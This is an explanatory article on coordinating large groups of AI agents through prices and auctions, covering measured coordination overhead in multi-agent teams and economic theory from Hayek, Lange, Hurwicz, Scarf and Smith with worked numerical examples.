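# Prices and markets as a way to coordinate large populations of AI agents

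## Coordination overhead, prices and auctions

In a market for AI agents, the agents buy and sell tasks, computing time or one another's services, and the resulting prices determine who does what. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act, for example by using tools, sending messages or paying. Most agents run on a large language model, a program that reads and writes text. Developers now run them in groups, usually of a handful but sometimes of several hundred on one software project. To coordinate the group, most systems have a lead agent assign tasks or let the agents discuss the work among themselves. Researchers have begun to try markets as an alternative, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices let many people adjust to one another even though nobody knows the whole situation.

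People are looking for an alternative because a group of capable agents is often slower than expected for its size, and sometimes slower than one agent alone.

### Why many capable agents can be slow

Coordination overhead is the messages, computation and time that a group uses to fit its members' actions together, in addition to the work itself. A lone agent has almost none, because everything it has read and decided is in one memory.

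Some of a group's slowness would remain even if coordination were free. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the greatest speedup S that s workers can reach on a job of which a fraction p can run in parallel:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the job can run in parallel, five workers finish at most 1.67 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish more than twice as fast. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared this limit with the performance of teams of up to five agents on sets of twenty programming subtasks. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, the median speedup was 1.36. When the agents discussed and chose their own subtasks, it was 0.88, so the typical team took longer than a single agent. These self-organising teams sent more messages, overwrote one another's files and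 spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. With fixed assignment, however, one slow agent could hold up the rest.

Waiting can take up even more of agents' time than talking. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes an experiment at the software company Cursor in which agents of equal rank shared one file that listed who was doing what. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Twenty agents got through as much work as one to three normally would, and spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Cursor then split the roles, so that planners created tasks and workers carried them out without talking to each other. That system ran several hundred agents at a time and peaked at about 1,000 saved code changes an hour. Work still queued at a single "integrator" agent, which all finished work had to pass through, so Cursor removed it.

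### How large the overhead is

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest controlled measurement of coordination overhead so far. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair, for a total of 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total text budget, about 4,800 tokens a trial (a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word). They measured overhead as the extra turns of reasoning and response that a team took compared with one agent.

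| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, answers pooled at the end | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Agents debating as peers | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Lead agent directing the others | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Lead agent plus talk among peers | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The teams that communicated took between three and a half and six times as many turns as the single agent and, on average, succeeded about as often. Results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents can study filings, news and operations separately, a team under a lead agent scored 81% higher than one agent. On a crafting game in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. A lead agent saved no turns over open debate, at least in these small teams of around three agents.

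Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns grow roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. The curve gives about 157 turns for ten agents, but this extrapolates from much smaller teams. Because the token budget was fixed, every token used for coordination left one fewer for reasoning. A developer willing to pay for more text would see a smaller penalty.

The models in that study date from 2025, and the evidence suggests that stronger models benefit less from coordination. Gains from teamwork tended to disappear once a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks, a finding that gave the 2026 journal version its title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The experiments in *COOP²* (2026) had a similar result in a timed survival game. Communication through a central agent raised the score of six agents running on the small model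 GPT-5.4-mini by about 60%, but cut the score of three agents running on the stronger GPT-5.4 by about 67%. The stronger agents' separate plans were already good, and synchronising them mostly used up time. Harder tasks would presumably make teamwork useful again.

Larger teams have had mixed results. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a debate in which every agent read what every other agent wrote. As the number of agents grew from two to sixteen, token use rose from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, while accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to 100 agents, using older open models, and gave each agent a slice of the data. On problems such as sorting, where any agent's answer may depend on any other agent's slice, no team of 50 or more succeeded.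 The agents had often collected part of what they needed but failed to combine it.

However, agents do not keep messaging every colleague separately as teams grow. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) logged 1,902 runs of coding teams and found that the number of messages at first grew almost with the square of team size, largely because of one early round of introductions. On a job of sixteen linked steps, the count then stopped growing, with 47.0 messages for eight agents and 46.8 for sixteen. The larger teams had switched from messaging one colleague at a time to broadcasting to the whole team.

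### An order, a discussion or a price

Suppose 1,000 agents share a computing cluster, and 100 of its GPUs (the chips that run AI models) are free for the next hour. Which agents get them?

A central scheduler can collect a report of what each agent needs, rank the needs, and send each agent an order. With 1,000 agents, that makes 2,000 messages, and the scheduler has to process every report. *SSR* (2026), a paper on picking suitable agents from a large registry, measured a similar load. When a language model read the description of every agent before choosing one, its input grew from 771 tokens with 10 agents to 63,645 tokens with 1,000, and its response time rose from 0.7 to 2.6 seconds. Adding a search step that first cut the list to ten brought the time back under 0.8 seconds, so the problem can be partly fixed. The other agents also have to wait while the scheduler decides. In *Multi-agent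 Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026), agents under a central planner stood idle for around 20 seconds whenever the planner called its model.

The agents could instead discuss the matter and reach a collective decision, which is a choice made for a group by a procedure its members recognise, such as a vote, a negotiated agreement or an order from an accepted leader. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 pairs for 1,000 agents. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) point out in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* that this formula counts possible conversations and doesn't predict how many will happen. If each agent broadcasts one message to all the others, only 1,000 messages are sent. But if every agent reads every broadcast from the others, the group still does 999,000 readings, and reading is a large part of what language model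 providers charge for.

In each auction round, 1,000 agents each send one bid for a GPU-hour. An auctioneer program sorts the bids and announces one price, at which the 100 highest bidders get their chips.

The count leaves out the work of forming a bid and the number of rounds, which can be large in some markets before the price settles. Forming a bid for an hour of computing may take little work, since the agent already knows what job it needs to run, but bidding on a task can take much more. In *MarketBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as bidders by Fradkin and Krishnan, each model read the full problem statement before it estimated its chance of success. If 1,000 agents each read a 1,000-token statement, one auction uses a million tokens, about sixteen times what the central selector in *SSR* needed to choose among the same number of agents. The auction may still be quick because the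 bidders can read in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total number of tokens.

The market's 1,001 messages are no great saving over the scheduler's 2,000 either. The large gap is between discussion and the other two methods, and it comes from sending one short message to one place, which has little to do with money. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) reports the same gap for teams of robot arms, with no market involved. Traffic grew with the square of team size when the arms negotiated in free dialogue, and in proportion to team size when each arm sent one fixed-length message per step. Qi and colleagues found another way to limit communication. Their agents posted results to a shared, searchable store, and each search returned only a few entries, however large the store was. Sixteen agents answered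 65% of the questions this way, against 38% for one.

A shared store spreads information but doesn't decide which 100 agents get the GPUs. Prices have two advantages over a scheduler for making that decision. First, the auctioneer doesn't need to understand the jobs, because each agent expresses its own job's value as a single number. Second, bidding discourages exaggeration. Any agent can tell a scheduler that its job is urgent, but an agent that bids high gives up credits it could have spent on something else. This second advantage holds only if credits are scarce and agents can use them later.

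### Prices and the main kinds of auction

A price is what a buyer gives up for one unit of a good. If a GPU-hour costs 3 credits, an agent that runs a job on one GPU for four hours pays 12 credits.

The clearing price is the price at which the amount buyers want equals the amount on offer. Say two GPU-hours are for sale, and four agents want one each and would pay at most 9, 7, 4 and 2 credits. At a price of 3, three agents want to buy and one goes without; at 8, only one buys and an hour stands empty. At 5, exactly two buy, and the market clears. (Any price above 4 and below 7 would do as well, so a clearing price need not be unique.)

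An auction finds both a price and a buyer. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid that its rivals cannot see, and the auctioneer opens all the bids at once. In the simplest version, the highest bidder wins and pays the amount it bid.

- Agents A, B and C value a GPU-hour at 9, 7 and 4 credits, and each bids that amount.
- A wins and pays 9, which leaves it no better off than if it had lost.

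A therefore has a reason to bid less than 9, and how much less depends on what it expects B to bid. Estimating B's bid is also overhead, even though it requires no messages.

A second-price auction removes most of the guesswork. Bids are still sealed, and the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid.

- A, B and C again bid 9, 7 and 4.
- A wins and pays 7.

A's bid now determines whether A wins but not what A pays. If A had bid 6, it would have lost an hour that it valued at 9 and could have bought for 7. If B had bid 10 to win, it would have paid 9 for an hour it valued at 7. Each agent does best to bid its true value whatever the others do, provided it knows that value and the bidders do not collude. When the auction is for a task, it runs in reverse. Agents bid the payment they would accept, and the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. Fradkin and Krishnan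 used a similar design in which a randomly drawn price limit replaced the rival bidder.

Both auctions have a single seller, or a single buyer of work. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers and trade whenever two offers are compatible. Stock exchanges work this way.

- Agent D has a spare GPU-hour and asks 5 credits; agent E offers 4, and nothing happens.
- Agent F then offers 6, and D and F trade at a price between 5 and 6.

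Trading can start before all the bids are in, which suits agents that arrive and finish at different times.

All of these procedures determine which agent gets a GPU-hour or a task. To act together, agents also need their separate actions to happen in a workable order and produce one combined result. Groups of people commonly arrange this through a collective decision, but for a large population of AI agents, such a decision would probably take a lot of time and communication. Someone has to choose the auction rules and distribute the credits before trading starts, possibly by order or vote. The question is whether, after that, a market can coordinate a thousand agents quickly when each buys what suits its own task and nobody decides for the group.

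## How one price can replace many messages

The argument for coordinating a large group through prices goes back to *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945). Hayek argued that an economy's main difficulty is that no one person knows what everybody wants and what resources exist, because this knowledge is spread in pieces over everyone in the economy. If one person had all of it, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic.

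### Hayek's tin example

Most of this knowledge is ordinary. Someone knows that a machine is standing idle, that a colleague's skill would be more useful elsewhere, or that a warehouse has enough surplus stock to cover an interruption in supply. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty. Facts like these change all the time, and they are lost in statistics because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location or quality. Those differences may determine which item to use. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decision.

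The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, though almost anything that happens there might affect what he ought to do. Hayek argued that he needs to know very little of it. Suppose someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin fails. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers use less tin or switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer, and so the adjustment spreads to people who have never bought tin. Hardly any of them know what happened. Hayek thought it "very significant" that they don't need to, because a tin user should economise in both cases, and by the same amount if the price rise is the same.

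He claimed that tens of thousands of people "move in the right direction" without being ordered to, and with perhaps a handful of them knowing the cause. He did not claim that the result is perfect.

### Whether a planning board could set the prices

The essay belonged to a long dispute about socialism. Around 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that an economy without market prices could not calculate rationally. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 with a plan called market socialism. As Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange* explains, the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set prices.

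Hayek and Lionel Robbins had objected that no board could in practice solve the thousands of equations that determine the right prices. Lange's board would not need to solve them, because it would start with arbitrary prices, raise the price of whatever ran short, lower the price of whatever piled up, and repeat. Economists call this tâtonnement, French for "groping". In the 1960s Lange wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, making the market look like an old-fashioned calculating device. He accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer.

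By 1945, both sides agreed that an economy needs prices. Trial and error is a good answer to the objection about equations, but a weaker one to Hayek's point about local knowledge. A board can only adjust the prices of goods on its list. If it posts a single price for a GPU-hour, it treats a chip with plenty of memory like one with little, and a chip next to the data like one on another continent. It can split GPU-hours into finer categories, but then it has more prices to adjust, and conditions may change before it has finished.

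Lange's board suits a computing cluster much better than a national economy, because the goods are few and fairly standard and a program can change a price every second. An auctioneer program that sells all of a cluster's GPU-hours at one price is a small planning board of this kind. It can also access more of the relevant knowledge than a national board could, because a developer can record everything the agents read. Copies of one model may start with little private knowledge, although each copy usually works on different files and learns how its own job is going.

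### The same price from two different causes

A small model shows what a price does in the tin example. Several agents share C GPU-hours, and agent i gets a value of wᵢ ln xᵢ from using xᵢ hours. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each additional hour is worth less than the one before. The weight wᵢ measures how much the agent's job benefits from computing. A planner who knew every weight would

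maximise Σ wᵢ ln xᵢ subject to Σ xᵢ = C

An extra minute of computing is worth wᵢ/xᵢ per hour to agent i. At the best allocation this figure has to be the same for all agents, because otherwise the planner could gain by moving time from one agent to another. Call the common figure p. Then

wᵢ / xᵢ = p, so xᵢ = wᵢ / p

The hours must add up to C, which gives

p = (Σ wᵢ) / C

This p is the shadow price, the gain in total value from one more unit of a scarce resource. (A whole extra hour adds slightly less than p, because the end of the hour is worth less than its beginning.)

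Without the planner, each agent can buy hours at a price of p credits per hour. An agent that maximizes wᵢ ln xᵢ − p xᵢ also buys wᵢ/p hours. So agents that consider only the price and their own jobs reach the planner's allocation, as long as the price is right and a credit is worth the same to each of them.

Three agents with weights 2, 4 and 6 share 12 GPU-hours. The price is the total weight divided by the capacity, or 12/12 = 1. Then either some chips fail and capacity drops to 8 hours, or a fourth agent with a weight of 6 arrives and capacity stays at 12.

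| | Sum of weights | Hours | Price | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | – |
| Chips fail | 12 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 | – |
| New agent arrives | 18 | 12 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 | 4 |

The first three agents pay 1.5 and buy the same hours in both cases. They can't tell from the price whether supply fell or demand rose, but, as Hayek argued about buyers of tin, knowing would not change what they should buy.

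In this example, ordering every agent to cut its use by a third would have worked equally well. Prices do better when agents differ in ways that only they know about. Suppose agent 1 can do its job on older chips at a cost of 1.2 credits for each GPU-hour replaced. When the main cluster's capacity falls to 8 hours and the price rises toward 1.5, agent 1 switches to the older chips. The two remaining agents have weights adding up to 10, so the price settles at 1.25, and they get 3.2 and 4.8 hours instead of 2.67 and 4. A scheduler that ordered cuts of a third would not have found this allocation unless it had asked agent 1 about older chips.

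A price is only one number, while describing a crop failure or a population boom might take thousands of variables. An article at Evonomics, an economics website, objects that a price therefore can't do what Hayek wanted. But Hayek did not need buyers to reconstruct the crop failure from the price of blueberries. In the table, any combination of weights and hours with the same ratio produces the same price, and the three agents can't use the detail that is lost.

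The objection is stronger when an agent can wait. An agent with a flexible job should postpone it if the broken chips will be back in an hour, but postponing for an hour achieves nothing if the fourth agent is staying for a month. The current price is 1.5 in both cases, so the agent can't use it to decide whether to wait. A market can deal with this by selling tomorrow's hours separately, since their price would stay at 1 if the chips are coming back and rise if the fourth agent is staying. This requires a price for each period and at least one agent that has found out how long the shortage will last.

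### How little information a market has to carry

Hayek compared markets only with central planning, but in 1960 Leonid Hurwicz gave economists a way to compare them with other systems too. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize Hurwicz shared that year, gives his definition of a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns those messages into an outcome. Auctions, votes and schedulers that collect reports are all mechanisms.

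Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, in 1974, and Hurwicz, in 1977, then proved a version of Hayek's claim. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) summarises it. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Under certain assumptions, no mechanism can verify that an allocation is Pareto efficient with fewer numbers than a competitive market. James Jordan proved in 1982 that the market is the only mechanism that does this with so few numbers while leaving nobody worse off than without trade. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends his result to economies that also produce goods.

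The assumptions matter a good deal for AI agents:

- Goods come in any amount, including fractions of a unit.
- Preferences are convex, which roughly means that agents prefer a mixture of goods to an extreme.
- Each agent cares only about what it receives itself.
- A small error in a message causes only a small error in its meaning. Without this condition, a mechanism could cheat the count by packing many numbers into one, for instance by alternating their digits.

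*Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) derives that a market with N agents and L goods must communicate at least N(L − 1) numbers when each agent starts with a known stock of every good. If three agents trade GPU-hours for credits, then N = 3 and L = 2, so three numbers are enough: the price and the hours that two of the agents get. The third agent gets the remaining hours, and the payments follow from the price. With 1,000 agents and ten goods, the minimum is 9,000 numbers, of which only nine are prices and the rest specify who gets what.

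So a price replaces the descriptions of what every agent needs, but not the messages used to hand out the goods. An agent's preferences over ten goods are a function, and reporting them completely would take infinitely many numbers. A price therefore reduces communication when needs are hard to describe. In the model with logarithms, a single weight described each agent's needs, so a planner could have asked for that weight, and a price would not have reduced communication.

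Segal uses a small example to show why prices arise. Two agents want one item, here a GPU-hour, and each values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3 credits. If both report their values, they send two bits each, four in total (a bit is one yes-or-no answer). They need only two bits, the minimum, if agent 1 reports just whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3) and agent 2 then decides who gets the hour. If agent 1 reports "low", agent 2 takes the hour unless its own value is 0. If agent 1 reports "high", agent 2 takes it only if its own value is 3. The hour always goes to an agent that values it at least as much as the other does. The two messages also establish a price, although neither agent states one. For example, if agent 1 reports "low" and agent 2 takes the hour, the price is 1 credit, because agent 1 would not pay more than that and agent 2 would pay at least that much.

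Nisan and Segal proved that this holds generally when agents can compensate one another with money. Any exchange of messages that finds the most valuable allocation also reveals prices that support it, even if all the agents are honest. A developer who owns every agent and trusts their reports would therefore still end up with something equivalent to prices, whether or not any credits change hands. But these prices can be far more complicated than one number per good, especially when agents want bundles.

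Accepting a slightly worse allocation can greatly reduce communication. For identical items, such as GPU-hours on one cluster, Nisan and Segal found that finding the best allocation can require as much communication as sending one agent's full list of values, one for each possible number of hours. Finding an allocation whose total value is within a fixed tolerance of the best takes a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

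The N(L − 1) count covers only verifying an allocation, but a market also has to find one. Economists picture verification as an all-knowing oracle announcing the prices and the allocation, after which each agent answers yes or no. In the example with failed chips, the oracle would announce a price of 1.5 and allocations of 1.33, 2.67 and 4 hours. Agent 1 divides its weight of 2 by 1.5, gets 1.33, and accepts. The other two agents do the same with their own weights, so verification takes one round.

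A real market has no oracle, so it has to search for the new price. If the board still charged the old price of 1, demand would be 12 hours and supply would be 8, but in general these figures would not be enough to work out the new price. The board would have to try a price, collect the replies and try again. Segal notes that such searches converge very quickly in some settings, but that nobody can guarantee this in general. The theorems therefore give the minimum communication a market needs, and the search can require much more.

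### When agents misreport their demand

The counts also assume that agents report truthfully, but in a small market an agent may gain by misreporting. Suppose the three agents each name a sum to spend, and the auctioneer divides the 12 hours in proportion. If they spend 2, 4 and 6 credits, the price is 1 and each agent gets the efficient number of hours. But agent 3 accounts for half the demand, so its spending pushes up the price it pays. If it spends about 3.7 credits instead of 6, the price falls to 0.81. It gets 4.6 hours instead of 6, so it loses 1.6 credits in value but saves 2.3 credits in payment. The other agents end up with hours that would have been worth more to agent 3.

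According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism can guarantee a Pareto-efficient outcome while also making honesty every agent's best choice, whatever the others do, and leaving nobody worse off for taking part.

In a larger population, an agent's best offer is closer to its honest one. Among 1,000 agents like agent 3, with capacity scaled up to match, the best offer is only about 0.1% below the honest one. As support for Hayek, the Academy also cites 1985 work by Robert Wilson showing that double auctions aggregate traders' private information better as the number of traders grows. A large population of AI agents would be in a better position than a team of three, unless many of the agents run on the same model and shade their bids in the same way, or one owner bids for all of them.

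### Whether anyone would pay to gather information

Suppose one agent spends 2,000 tokens reading maintenance logs and learns that a third of the cluster will be offline tomorrow. It starts buying tomorrow's hours while they are cheap, which raises the price. If the price immediately rises far enough to reflect the news, every other agent can learn the same thing from the price without reading the logs. The agent that read them gains nothing from the tokens it spent, so next time no agent reads them. But then the price doesn't reflect maintenance, and an agent that did read the logs would make a profit.

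*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) uses this circle to argue that when information is costly, a market whose prices reveal everything can have no equilibrium. In the model, traders choose between a safe asset and a risky one that returns θ + ε. Any trader can pay c to learn θ, but no one can learn ε. Traders who don't pay try to infer θ from the price. They can't do so perfectly because the asset's supply also varies at random and they don't see it, so a high price could mean either a high θ or a small supply.

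Hayek's tin users had the same difficulty, and for them it was harmless. Here it is what makes information worth buying, since the informed traders keep part of their advantage. Traders switch between paying and not paying until both groups do equally well. At that point

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where ρ² measures how much the price reveals about θ, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The letter a stands for the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, so a large n means that the information is good. If n = 1 and ac = 0.05, then ρ² is about 0.89. If the cost of information falls to a tenth of that, ρ² rises to about 0.99. The formula holds as long as some traders, but not all, buy the information.

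The formula doesn't include the amount of random variation in supply, because when supply is more erratic, more traders pay for information, which exactly offsets the extra noise. With no noise at all, though, there is no equilibrium. Grossman and Stiglitz called their result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Prices are informative but never fully so, which is compatible with Hayek's more modest claim that people adjust in the right direction. For AI agents that can read a log file for a fraction of a cent, prices could be close to fully informative.

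The objection is also weak for much of the knowledge Hayek's essay describes, because people pick it up in the course of their work. An agent learns how badly it needs a GPU by doing its job, and it gains from acting on this even if the price then reveals its need to everyone. The problem is more serious for facts that affect all agents alike, such as tomorrow's capacity. Instead of relying on trading profits to solve it, a developer could pay one agent to read the logs and publish what it finds.

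### Prices computed from gradients

Bidding is not the only way to get prices for AI agents. Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, a proposal first posted in December 2025, calculates them. A planner writes down a loss function, which measures how far the agents' combined output is from the goal. It then computes how much a small change in each agent's action would reduce the loss, using backpropagation, the method by which developers train neural networks. That quantity, the negative gradient of the loss, is the agent's price:

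pᵢ = −∂L / ∂xᵢ

Each agent subtracts its own marginal cost, which it never reveals, and changes its action in whichever direction is still profitable.

Grassi illustrates this with two agents whose outputs x₁ and x₂ should add up to a target, with the squared error as the loss. Suppose the target is 10, agent 1 has a private cost of x₁², and agent 2 has no cost. If both start at 4, the total is 2 short and each agent faces a price of 4. Agent 1's marginal cost is 8, which is above the price, so it cuts back. Agent 2 has no cost, so it expands. They settle at 0 and 10, which is the best outcome, without the planner learning agent 1's costs. If thinking also adds to an agent's costs, each agent stops adjusting once another step would cost more than it gains, and the group ends up near the best outcome.

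The planner here closely resembles Lange's board, except that it can calculate which way and how steeply to adjust each price. To do this, it needs to know the loss function exactly. Grassi notes that if the planner also knew the agents' costs and could assign their actions, the method would have no informational advantage over ordinary distributed computing. The payments also don't balance, so the planner may have to put in money.

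In numerical experiments with up to ten million agents, the computation per round grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. When the loss is a sum over all agents, the number of rounds also grew in proportion, so ten times as many agents need about a hundred times as much total computation. Grassi's guarantees also require smooth, convex functions and actions that can vary continuously. They can apply to how long an agent runs a job, which it can adjust slightly in response to a gradient, but not to the assignment of a task that only one agent can do.

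## How a price is found, and how long it takes

The time a market takes to find its clearing price is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the time agents take to reply in each round. A small program can reply in less than a millisecond, but an agent that consults a language model may need a second or more, so the same procedure can be much slower with agents of the second kind.

### Raising and lowering a price in rounds

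Tâtonnement, the method Lange wanted his planning board to use, goes back to the French economist Léon Walras in 1874. In each round an auctioneer announces a price, every agent replies with the amount it would buy, and the auctioneer moves the price in proportion to the gap between demand and supply:

p(t+1) = p(t) + k(demand − supply)

The number k sets the size of the step. Nobody trades until the price has settled.

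In the earlier example with failed chips, the agents together want 12/p GPU-hours at a price of p, and supply has fallen to 8. The auctioneer starts at the old price of 1. Demand is then 12 hours, 4 more than supply, so the auctioneer raises the price by 0.4 if k = 0.1 and by 1.6 if k = 0.4.

| Round | Price with k = 0.1 | Price with k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
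| 2 | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.21 |

With the small step, the price comes within 1% of the clearing price of 1.5 after four rounds. With the large step, it never gets that close and ends up alternating between 1.2 and 2.0. At 1.2 the agents want 10 hours, so the auctioneer raises the price by 0.8. At 2.0 they want only 6, so the auctioneer lowers it by 0.8.

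The slope of demand sets the limit between the two cases. Near the clearing price, demand falls by 12/p² = 12/1.5², or about 5.33 hours per credit. If the price is too high by a small amount e, the next round changes the error to about e(1 − 5.33k). This is smaller in size than e only if 5.33k is less than 2, so k must be below 0.375. The best value is half of that, 0.1875, which brings the price to 1.501 in three rounds.

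So the auctioneer needs to know roughly how strongly demand reacts to the price, and it may not have that information. If the population and the cluster both grow tenfold, the clearing price stays at 1.5, but every shortage is ten times as large. The limit on the step size k then falls to 0.0375, so a step of 0.1 that works for three agents would fail for thirty. Dividing the shortage by total supply before adjusting the price fixes this scaling problem. Late replies can also make the price swing, and this risk is greater in fast trading.

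With 1,000 agents, each round requires one announcement and 1,000 replies, so four rounds take about 4,000 messages, compared with 1,001 for a sealed-bid auction. If every reply involves a two-second call to a language model, the price takes eight seconds to settle.

### When prices go round in circles

With only one good for sale, small enough price steps lead to a clearing price. With several goods, changing one price also shifts demand for the others. Economists call goods gross substitutes if raising the price of one never reduces demand for another, as when agents switch to old chips because new ones have become more expensive. *Tractable General Equilibrium* (Goktas, Chura and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1958 that tâtonnement converges in this case if prices adjust continuously. Later researchers proved the same for a version that adjusts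 prices in separate rounds, and showed that the number of rounds grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

Many goods are not substitutes. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, constructed an economy of three traders and three goods in which prices never settle. Translated to computing, each agent owns one unit of one resource and needs two resources in equal amounts:

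- Agent 1 owns GPU time and needs GPU time and memory.
- Agent 2 owns memory and needs memory and bandwidth.
- Agent 3 owns bandwidth and needs bandwidth and GPU time.

The market clears when all three prices are equal, and each agent then gets half a unit of both resources it needs. If GPU time instead costs 1.2 and the other two cost 1, Agent 1 is richer and buys 0.545 units each of GPU time and memory, while Agent 3 can afford only 0.455 units each of bandwidth and GPU time. Total demand for GPU time is still one unit, so its price does not change, even though it is too high. Memory runs short and its price rises, while bandwidth is left over and its price falls, so the error moves to the next good without getting smaller.

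Scarf proved that this continues forever. If each price changes at a rate equal to the shortage of its good, the product of the three prices and the sum of their squares both stay constant. When the squares add up to 3, the product is 1 at the clearing prices and less than 1 everywhere else, so prices that start anywhere else never reach the clearing point. If the auctioneer adjusts prices in separate rounds rather than continuously, they spiral outwards.

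The example is extreme, but Scarf found others with less rigid preferences and concluded that instability was "a relatively common phenomenon". The instability also doesn't depend on an auctioneer. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* describes a 2004 laboratory experiment in which people traded Scarf's goods in a double auction, and average prices circled in the predicted direction.

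AI agents often need chips, memory and bandwidth together, just as the traders in Scarf's example needed their goods in combination. But prices keep circling only if agents' incomes also rise and fall with the prices of what they own. If one operator owns the whole cluster and gives each agent a fixed allowance of credits, this feedback is missing, and prices should settle if they are adjusted in small enough steps. The feedback would return if agents earned their credits by renting resources to one another.

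Goktas and colleagues found a modified process that converges even in Scarf's economy. The auctioneer first tries a provisional set of prices, then uses the agents' replies to adjust the original prices, so each adjustment takes two rounds. In simulations with up to 1,000 consumers and 1,000 goods, prices converged every time. Convergence is guaranteed only if demand changes smoothly enough along the path the prices take, which is hard to check in advance. Even then, reducing the error to a tenth of its size may take a hundred times as many rounds.

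### Trading before the price has settled

In a double auction, agents trade as soon as two offers match, without waiting for the search for a price to end. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, ran markets of this kind in classrooms. Each buyer received a card with the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card with the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes they called out offers, and anyone who made a deal dropped out. Then the market reopened with the same cards.

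In the first experiment, the cards of eleven buyers and eleven sellers ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, and supply and demand crossed at $2.00. The average price was $1.80 in the first period, $1.86 in the second and $2.02 in the third, and then stayed at $2.03. In another experiment the average started at $2.12, far below the predicted $3.40, and reached $3.32 by the fourth period. The traders had no auctioneer and didn't know supply or demand, but they got close to the clearing price within about half an hour.

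Smith thought this depended on every offer being public and nobody colluding. When he changed the cards partway through an experiment, prices moved towards the new clearing level, sometimes after an erratic phase. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports later experiments in which market power, the ability of a few traders to influence the price, consistently pushed prices away from the clearing level.

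Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested whether these results depended on the traders' shrewdness by replacing people with programs that bid at random. A buyer program assigned a value of 90 for a unit bid any number up to 90 with equal probability, and a seller program with a cost of 50 asked for any number from 50 up to 200. The programs had no memory and did not learn. Their only restriction was that they could not offer to trade at a loss.

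Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that traders achieved. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that they ran markets of twelve traders under five patterns of supply and demand. People achieved close to 99%, as did random programs that were barred from trading at a loss. Random programs without that restriction achieved about 90%. Sunder recalled in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022) that he and Gode spent months looking for a programming error that would explain the result.

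Much of a market's ability to get goods to the agents that value them most comes from its rules. Suppose one GPU-hour is for sale, and one agent values it at 1 credit while many others value it at 0.5. If the operator picks an agent at random, the hour almost certainly goes to one of the others, and half the value is lost. If instead each agent bids a random amount up to its own value and the highest bid wins, the best bid among the others will be almost 0.5, and the first agent will beat it half the time. The expected value is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75.

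This is also the worst case, because if the crowd's value is closer to 1, less is lost when its members win, and if it is lower, they win less often. According to Sunder, letting sellers make random offers too raises the lower limit from 75% to 81%, if the market collects everyone's offers before matching them and traders can keep making new ones. With a single round of offers, a random buyer and seller who could gain from a trade agree only half the time. A market that matches offers as soon as they are compatible is less efficient, but traders find out the price sooner.

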